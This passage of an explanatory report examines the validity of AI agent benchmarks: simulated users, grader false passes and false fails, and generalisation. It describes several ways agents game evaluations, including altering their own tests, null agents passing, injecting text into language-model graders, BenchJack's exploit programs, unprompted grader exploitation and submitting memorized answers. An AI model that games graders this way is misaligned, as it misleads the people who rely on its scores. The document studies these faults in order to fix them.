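τ-bench, which appeared in 2024, is a widely used example. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The simulated customer receives a private instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database, but it must get the customer's wishes through conversation. Afterwards, a program checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. In a successor,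 τ²-bench, the customer can use tools as well, as in technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people. The people attempted all 165 tasks with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, and the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. The researchers also tried 31 language models as customers. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

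The simulated customers were easier to help than real people. People often opened with a message like "I need help with a return" and left the agent to ask for the rest, while the models tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once. People's messages were short in 29% of turns and polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted one model to act more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but it became less similar to them overall.

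Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from no successes to five. They then compared the simulated success rate *s*<sub>i</sub> at each level with the rate *h*<sub>i</sub> for human customers, using

error = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> |*h*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>|

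where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the share of human attempts at that level. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The averages hide most of this error, because the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people and 50% with simulated customers, the latter a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

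The simulation also matched some groups of customers better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A benchmark with only simulated customers would not have shown that the agent served one group worse.

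Both experiments may make people seem like more difficult customers than they are. The participants were acting out written instructions, so they could misread a request that a real customer would already know. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures, compared with 40% in simulated conversations. Some of those mistakes are typical of real customers, but others may come from the role-play.

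### The case for simple environments

A realistic environment can make a failure harder to explain. When an agent fails on a live site, it may have misread the page, planned badly or clicked before a button was ready, and researchers can't restore the same moment to find out which. Bai and colleagues could change one thing at a time, such as whether a notice explained the double click. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of checkpoints with the notice and 28.9% without it, so it was better at using the written rule than at discovering it.

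Agents can also learn useful skills in simple environments. Microsoft's two smaller worlds contain little except date pickers and search filters in many designs. Training on these alone raised the model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 29.5% to 34.3%, more than half the gain from training on all twelve. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that 58% of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web involved filters or sorting. Training in a narrow environment can therefore help agents on real websites if researchers first find out which skill the agents lack.

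A simple test may also be enough for choosing between models. In StressWeb, the two models that did best on the clean sites also had the highest average scores on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from fifth to third and the bottom two swapped places, but the order otherwise stayed the same.

To show that realism improves prediction, researchers would have to measure how well agents do in actual use and compare the results with scores on simple and realistic tests. Suppose three agents score 60%, 70% and 80% on a simple test and complete 40%, 50% and 60% of their users' real requests. The simple test overestimates each agent by 20 points, so anyone who knows this can subtract 20 and predict real use perfectly. If the second agent instead completes only 30% of real requests because it can't handle pop-ups, the simple test ranks it wrongly, and a test with pop-ups might not. A more realistic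 test is worth the extra effort if it reduces ranking errors like this one for agents and tasks that its designers had not seen.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a cheap version of this check for simulated customers. Researchers would compare many agents in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same.

A customer quoted in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 provides a little evidence. The customer tested the model on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association portals, and it succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73 to 79% for earlier computer-use models. The 95% is much closer to GPT-5.4's score on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites (92.8%), than to its score on WebArena-Verified, which uses test websites (67.3%). But the portals may simply have suited the agent, and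 OpenAI chose which customers to quote. A convincing comparison would need many agents and many kinds of work, including tasks that change real accounts.

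## Do benchmark graders detect whether the task was done?

Different graders may explain part of the 25-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores on Online-Mind2Web and WebArena-Verified. A grader violates outcome validity when it passes an agent that failed the task or fails one that completed it. Since 2025, researchers have found both kinds of error in the benchmarks that AI companies cite most often. Some of these errors distort scores by more than the differences between competing models.

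### How grading errors distort a score

Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, *a* the share of its failures that the grader passes, and *b* the share of its successes that the grader fails. The reported score is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose a weak agent completes 20% of its tasks, a strong agent completes 60%, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of completed tasks. The table shows how the agents' scores change as the false-pass rate *a* rises.

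| False-pass rate | Weak agent's score | Strong agent's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 54% | 36 points |
| 20% | 34% | 62% | 28 points |
| 50% | 58% | 74% | 16 points |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | None |

False passes help the weak agent more because it fails more often. At a false-pass rate of 50%, it gets 18 points for tasks it completed and 40 for tasks it didn't.

In general, the reported gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. A false-pass rate of 80% would shrink the example's 40-point gap to 4 points, less than the chance error in a test of 100 tasks.

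The formula also gives the range of possible scores, from *a* for an agent that completes no tasks to 1 − *b* for a perfect agent. If *b* is 20%, an agent that scores 78% may have almost no room to improve.

The table uses the same grader error rates for both agents, but an agent that is good at making failures look like successes will have a higher false-pass rate. If the grader passes 60% of the weak agent's failures and 5% of the strong agent's, the weak agent ranks first, with a score of 66% to the strong agent's 56%.

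### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for finding such faults. They started with 78 benchmarks, nearly all used by eight AI companies to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025, and concentrated on 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on published reports of faults, good practice in existing benchmarks and their own experience of building benchmarks.

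The checklist has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how a benchmark reports its results. Some items apply only to certain graders. If a grader searches for a phrase in the agent's answer, the reviewer checks whether an answer with "not" in front of the phrase would still pass, and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. Other items cover whether the agent can access the correct answers, whether data from an earlier attempt remains in the environment, and whether a program can solve every task, which would show that all are possible.

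Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected. Seven benchmarks violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. The number of failures says little about their size, which varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | The agent could alter the tests that graded it | Up to 100% without doing any of the jobs |
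| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible tasks | 38% for a null agent |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or its layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Answer matching ignored irrelevant text, and a language-model grader accepted some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

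The τ-bench result came from a null agent, which does nothing or returns an empty answer. In the impossible tasks, the grader mainly checked that the database hadn't changed, and a null agent never changes it. These tasks made up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the shop section. An agent based on GPT-4o that did serve customers scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the null agent.

Running a null agent is an easy way to test a grader, and any score above zero reveals a fault. But a score of zero doesn't show that the grader is sound. A null agent would have scored zero on both SWE-Lancer and KernelBench, because their graders' faults affected scores only when an agent submitted something.

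Even a small false-pass rate can change rankings when agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found agents had passed 5.2% of tasks on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench during its development. The benchmark tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one kind of attack, its grader checked whether a certain command appeared in the database log, but not whether the command had run. The grader therefore passed some attacks that had failed. Fixing the faults the checklist exposed reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

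### BenchJack

Working through a checklist takes skilled people a long time, and they have to repeat it whenever a benchmark changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search with a system called BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. They first reviewed known incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes:

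| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can affect the grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solutions |
| Agent's input run as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote |
| Unprotected language-model grader | The grader may treat text in the agent's answer as an instruction |
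| Weak text matching | Wrong or irrelevant answers can match the expected one |
| Gaps in the grading logic | Some attempts skip a check, or an error counts as a pass |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on a result that the agent could have written or changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, which can make other flaws worse |

BenchJack audits a benchmark in three stages:

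1. It reads the benchmark's code to find out how the tasks, the agent and the grader interact.
2. It searches for all eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects.
3. It builds a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything, then runs and improves it.

The program has to enter the benchmark in the normal way and may use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

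Wang, Li and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its programs achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of different kinds of task, where they scored below 90%. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws matters much less than whether any of them affects every task.

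BenchJack shows how high a program can score without the ability the test is meant to measure, as the Brute did when it beat learning agents at Atari without looking at the screen. BenchJack doesn't show how ordinary agents earned their published scores. It found that *a* in the formula can approach 100% for a program designed to exploit the grader. For an agent that attempts the tasks honestly, *a* may be close to zero, although some models exploit graders unprompted.

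Repairs worked well on some benchmarks and badly on others. A second coding agent patched each benchmark once, which stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack then searched for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a command-line terminal, remained highly exploitable. Wang, Li and colleagues blame basic design choices that a patch can't easily undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

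The four sounder benchmarks were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no more exploits on those two, but a different auditor might. The exploit rate also doesn't show whether the patched graders still accept all correct work.

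### Correct work marked wrong

A stricter grader can lower *a* and raise *b*. Avoiding both errors is hard. For example, the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept some wrong repairs and reject some correct ones.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report in open-source software. The agent sees the report and the code, but not the tests that will grade its fix. OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It withdrew its support for that benchmark in February 2026.

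OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, which made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for a capable person:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In one case they imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the fault report never mentioned. A repair that used any other name failed.
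- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the report hadn't requested. One original software change had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found difficult. They imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%, are faulty. An agent that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

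Some models could pass faulty tasks because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes and predicted that hidden tests would check for it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

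The false-fail rate therefore differs between agents. If two agents are equally good at repairing software, the one that has memorized the original repair will score higher, because it can supply the details the tests require. A higher score on the faulty tasks may mean only that a model was trained on more of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

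If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. In other broken tasks, a model could have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

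These faults in both benchmarks come from the way programmers write tests. Programmers write them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the bug report leaves out, rather than to recognise every acceptable solution. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Correcting WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena's graders also make errors in both directions. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the graders inflated scores, but other researchers found that they failed many correct answers. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks and found faults in 134. In 75 of these, the instructions were ambiguous or the expected answer was wrong. In the other 59, the grader was at fault, for example because it required an exact match when the agent hadn't been told to return only the answer. The paper estimates that such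 faults would limit scores to about 80%. The best WebArena agents score 74 to 76%, so their scores may have little room to rise.

Agent developers have sometimes corrected benchmarks themselves. The developers of the Surfer 2 agent changed 71 tasks (*Surfer 2*, 2025). Some changes fixed spelling mistakes, while others changed the expected answer, such as an order count corrected from 24 to 21. The developers also changed how they graded answers. Such corrections can be entirely justified, but they make the agent's score hard to compare with others, and developers have more reason to look for faults in the tasks their agent failed.

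*WebArena Verified* avoids this problem by providing a shared correction. It audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. Its grader compares answers by type, so it can treat two ways of writing the same date or price as equal. It no longer searches for the expected answer inside a longer text. If a task changes something on a website, the grader checks the stored data.

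Agents also have to answer in a fixed format. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* describes separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and any information the agent found. An agent that can't complete a task can no longer give an empty answer and has to give a specific reason, such as that the item doesn't exist or that the agent lacks permission. These changes reduced wrongly failed attempts by about 11% for the one agent the researchers tested.

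Even a corrected benchmark can deteriorate. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of the benchmark's 812 tasks, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers could not download.

People can also review an agent's attempts one at a time. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined every failed attempt on a smaller version of WebArena and changed the verdict to success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. They preferred the website's stored data to screenshots, and screenshots to the agent's own account, and they published the original score alongside the corrected one. This kind of correction can only raise a score, because it lowers only *b* and wrongly passed attempts still count as successes.

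In OSWorld, many faults appeared after publication. Some graders looked for particular elements in the code of live websites, and when the sites changed their layouts, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points on the Chrome tasks. Developers now report scores on the corrected OSWorld-Verified, but a grader that depends on outside websites needs to be rechecked whenever those sites change.

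### Language models as graders

Writing and maintaining a separate check for every task takes a lot of work, so many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. The model usually receives the instruction and a record of the attempt, such as screenshots and actions. One grader can then cover thousands of tasks, including those on live websites where researchers can't inspect the database.

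Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared such graders with people. They collected 931 attempts by four agents at tasks on Android phones, and two to four graduate students judged each one. Pairs agreed 88.4% of the time, and students settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then tested six grading methods with five models.

The graders matched the final human verdict in 76.4% to 90.9% of attempts. The most accurate method was also the simplest. It showed the grading model up to 48 screenshots from the attempt, along with the agent's actions. With GPT-5-mini, it was about as accurate as the best of the more complex methods and used less than a sixth as much text and image data. Showing only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, probably because the final screen doesn't always show what the agent did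 earlier.

A grader's accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to pass failures or reject successes. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that some models were too strict as graders and others too lenient. In their collection, 52.8% of attempts were successes. A grader could be 90% accurate on it by passing every success and 21% of failures, or by rejecting every failure and 19% of successes. For an agent that completes 10% of its tasks, the lenient grader would give a score of 29% and the strict one 8%.

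Older graders can have much higher error rates. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original WebVoyager grader passed at least 45% of failed attempts, and that WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, passed at least 22%. In an earlier test, the WebVoyager grader had agreed with people 85.3% of the time. A grader that does well on one set of attempts can therefore do badly on another, especially if newer agents fail in less obvious ways.

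Rosset and colleagues built a new grader that works roughly as follows:

1. It writes a list of requirements from the instruction alone, before seeing the attempt, so that it can't fit the requirements to what the agent did.
2. It finds the screenshots most relevant to each requirement.
3. It scores the attempt with and without the screenshots, to catch claims that the agent made up.
4. It looks for harmful extras, such as a warranty that the user didn't ask for.
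5. It gives separate verdicts on how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result.

The separate verdicts matter when a website blocks a competent agent. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it without a login, the grader can give it full credit for its work and still record that the task failed. With a single score, a benchmark would have to either mark the agent down for a failure the website caused or report a purchase that never happened.

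The new grader agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues give its false-pass rate as "near zero" in their summary and as 1 to 8% in their introduction. The new grader uses GPT-5.2, while the older graders used GPT-4o and o4-mini, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the grader's design.

*VeriCUA* (2026) presents a grader that explores the application after the agent has finished and then writes its own checks, instead of relying on the record of the attempt. The table compares it on OSWorld with a model that judges screenshots and with one that writes checks without exploring first. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each grader's error rates.

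| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | How a true 10-point gap would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging screenshots | 27.9% | 25.0% | 4.7 points |
| Model writing checks | 25.9% | 21.9% | 5.2 points |
| *VeriCUA* | 13.9% | 28.7% | 5.7 points |

*VeriCUA*'s grader halved the false passes but also failed more good work, so it would separate two agents only slightly better. It gave no verdict on 22% of the attempts, and counting these as failures lowers its measured success in recognising good work. When it did give a verdict, it was right 88.7% of the time. Researchers could therefore use its verdicts and have people grade the undecided attempts.

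Language-model graders also increasingly provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained phone agents with several graders, and the more accurate graders produced better agents. A lenient grader can recreate the CoastRunners problem in training, because the agent learns to do whatever earns a pass.

### Re-checking scores or auditing protocols

Two proposals from 2026 would examine the records of attempts after a benchmark has scored them. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-check individual scores. They ask four questions about each recorded pass:

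- Does the benchmark's own grader give the same result when they run it again on the saved output?
- Did the agent compute or look up its answer, or did it simply type in a value with no visible source?
- Does the agent's final claim match the re-graded result?
- Does the score stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five attempts?

Five agents were tested on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench. The other passes may still be genuine, because a pass also fails a check if nobody can re-run the grader, or if the agent completed the task properly but can't do so every time.

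Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audit the whole evaluation protocol, including the files, tools and feedback available to the agent. Their method, HackDetect, uses a language model to determine whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A score counts as inflated only if all three are true, so opening a hidden answer file without using it doesn't count.

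In one task, an agent had to find an efficient fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. The task description included a published optimum of 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published sequence, and the grader gave it full credit, although the agent's record contained no search. Checking only the outcome would have found nothing wrong because the answer was correct, but the score didn't show that the agent could discover such a solution.

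Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

where *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it. They audited 2,385 attempts on 15 benchmarks. Where they had both scores, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't an average for all the attempts, because *G* requires a comparable attempt without the shortcut. If there isn't one, the audit can identify the shortcut but not measure its effect.

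The two methods would miss different faults. Sediqin and colleagues treat the benchmark's own grader as the authority on correctness, so if KernelBench's tests are too weak, faulty code will pass again on the second run, and the record will show that the agent wrote it. They also acknowledge that an invented value can look computed if the agent passes it through a script. HackDetect could catch a shortcut that the grader accepts every time, but it doesn't test whether an agent can repeat a success. It may miss an answer that the model remembers from training, since remembering leaves no file access or web search in the record.

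Neither method is good at finding correct work that a grader rejects. HackDetect looks for scores that are too high. Sediqin and colleagues can restore credit when only the format of an answer was wrong, but a software repair that fails because it uses a different function name will fail again when they re-run the tests. If the agent truthfully reported that it had fixed the fault, their method could even label that report a false claim. OpenAI had at least six engineers read each SWE-bench Verified task it audited, and found that some tests reject correct work.

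## Do agent scores hold on new tasks and repeated runs?

Even with a perfect grader, a score only measures how an agent did on certain tasks in a particular run. Anyone who wants to use the agent also needs to know whether it can handle tasks it hasn't practised and whether it will succeed again on the same ones.

### Games that agents have never seen

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, thinks AI's victories at chess, Go and Atari have misled people. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argued that AI still can't learn an unfamiliar game the way people do. They wrote that when a language model plays a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure", according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

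NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises why three kinds of AI struggle with unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learning produces agents that can play one game and may fail if its colours change. Planning programs, such as chess engines, try out moves in a fast simulation, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models are trained mainly on text rather than play, and those that finish well-known games often rely on tools made for those games.

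Togelius and his colleagues proposed a test in which an agent must win the top 100 games on Steam, a computer game store, or on Apple's App Store. The agent can't train on the games beforehand, and it gets only about as much playing time as a person needs.

Early results supported them. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Togelius helped develop, described games in a special language so that researchers could keep adding new ones. After updating an older game benchmark for language models, Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them" (NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*). *AI GameStore* (2026), with 100 games based on the App Store and Steam charts, came closest to the proposed test. In February, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

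Scores on another test of unfamiliar games then rose very quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, keeps some games hidden so that developers can't train on them.

An agent's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the baseline. A score of 100% is better than an ordinary player would manage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

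ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.8% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

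At least in games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the strongest models are no longer almost certain to fail. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Several smaller models still scored below 6% in the autumn.

These results don't settle whether an agent could pass Togelius's test. ARC-AGI-3's games advance only when the player acts, always respond to an action in the same way and have a fixed goal. A commercial game may last dozens of hours and let players choose their own goals. Developers can also practise on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a model may learn what such puzzles tend to be like without seeing the hidden ones.

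Commercial games provide a little evidence. OpenAI points to a recording of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But that data may have included a lot about the first *Slay the Spire*, and one win is weak evidence of how the model would do in the other 99 games in a top 100.

Togelius's objection to planning programs has weakened too, because a language model can sometimes write the missing simulation. Lehrach et al. (2026), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a model turn a game's rules into code and then used a conventional planner to search for good moves. This approach matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games, four of which were new. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote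 a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go.

### Real-time games

ARC-AGI-3 avoids Universe's problem of games running while the agent chose an action. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with and without this problem. The full benchmark has ten games from the 1990s, including *Doom II* and *Kirby's Dream Land*, and most of them run in real time. The Lite version has three of these games and pauses them while the model thinks. The score is the share of a game the agent completes, judged by the last checkpoint it reaches.

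The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48% on the full benchmark and 1.6% on the Lite version, which pauses the games. The Lite score is higher because it averages over three games instead of ten. With or without the pause, each model reached only one checkpoint, in *Kirby*. That checkpoint was worth 4.8%, which averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three.

GPT-4o reached the *Kirby* checkpoint only when the game paused for its responses. When Zhang and colleagues measured progress between checkpoints by hand, every model did considerably better in the paused games. But speed was clearly not the only problem. In *Zelda*, models identified the exit at the bottom of the screen and kept pressing "down", even when their character wasn't in line with the door. In a simple practice game that required dragging a marker along a path, no model completed more than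 one of ten levels.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The games normally pause during the model's turn, but in a second version they keep running. A program reads the results from each game's internal variables instead of interpreting the screen. In April 2026, even the best agent was far from human performance in the paused version. Ouyang and colleagues also found that playing in real time added a separate difficulty. The models had probably read about many of the games, such as *Tetris* and *Pac-Man*, but knowing about a game evidently doesn't make a model good at playing it. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are now several versions old.

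### Websites that change

A web agent can save time by storing a procedure that worked, such as the steps for opening an issue on GitLab, and reusing it later. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests what happens to these stored procedures, called skills, when the website changes.

The benchmark has 355 tasks on GitLab, the online-shop system Magento and the publishing system WordPress. Between the original site and the changed one, the researchers kept four things the same: the goal, the items involved (such as a particular project or product), the functions needed to do the job, and the grading criteria. They then changed the site in three ways:

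- **Contextual shift:** the agent gets a different version or theme of the site, so menus and pages may have moved.
- **Perceptual shift:** the layout and the underlying code change, including the labels that a stored procedure may use to find a button.
- **Execution shift:** pop-ups block the page until the agent deals with them.

Agents learned skills on the original site and then attempted the tasks under six conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with four methods of learning skills, averaged over three fairly small or older models.

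| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 50.1 | 53.7 | 35.1 | 46.8 |
| Original, altered layout and code | 43.4 | 48.8 | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Original, pop-ups | 22.5 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 |
| New version | 41.3 | 41.8 | 17.8 | 41.2 |
| New version, altered layout and code | 37.7 | 33.2 | 13.9 | 32.7 |
| New version, pop-ups | 16.9 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 19.1 |

On the new version of the site, WALT kept 88% of its original success rate and SkillWeaver kept 51%. Pop-ups lowered every method's success rate more than the new version did, and the two together cut ASI's to less than a third of its original level.

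It's less clear that the stored skills caused the drop. On the new version, ASI used a skill about once in every ten tasks, and 13.5% of those calls failed. Failed calls therefore affected only one or two tasks in a hundred, yet its success rate fell by 12 points. SkillWeaver used skills much more often and only 2% of its calls failed, but its success rate halved. Some skills may have run without an error and done the wrong thing, and agents may have missed chances to use others. But much of the drop probably came from the models having more trouble with the changed site in general. Comparing these agents with the same models without stored skills would help separate problems with the skills from that general difficulty.

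Chen and colleagues also tried a partial remedy, a program that checks which of up to two possible actions the current page allows at each step and has a language model choose. With the same stored skills, this raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3% in tests with GPT-5 mini. It helped most with pop-ups on the original site, where success rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. On the new version without other changes, the gain was only half a percentage point.

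### New tasks and new sites

SkillShift-Bench changes a site the agent has already learned. Most benchmarks change even less, testing new tasks on the same site. New tasks alone are a weaker test than a new site, because the agent can reuse almost everything it has learned about the old one.

Suppose an agent has practised closing issues on GitLab, and the test asks it to assign an issue to a colleague. The task is new, but only the assigning step is unfamiliar, because the agent already knows how to find the project, open its list of issues and save a change. On a rival service, it might have to work out every step, and even what that service calls an issue. An agent that scored low on the GitLab test would probably do badly on the rival service too, but a high score wouldn't guarantee that it would do well there.

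A model that Microsoft trained in generated applications improved far more in those applications than on live websites, although the live tests also involved different kinds of tasks.

ASI completed 60.3% of tasks on WordPress, 27.8% on Magento and 20.8% on GitLab, an average of 36.3%. Nobody could confidently predict from these scores how it would do on a fourth system. Adding a thousand tasks on the same three systems to the benchmark's 355 would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't improve that prediction much because the benchmark would still cover only three systems.

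Holding out whole sites means researchers must build or maintain more of them, and the held-out sites are no longer secret if developers can inspect them. A company that wants an agent to use one internal system doesn't need held-out sites. It should test the agent on new tasks in that system and repeat the test after each update.

### The same task again

An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time, because language models choose their outputs partly at random and websites don't always behave the same way. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of two successes in a row is *p* × *p*, and the chance of *k* successes in a row is

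*p*<sup>k</sup>

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

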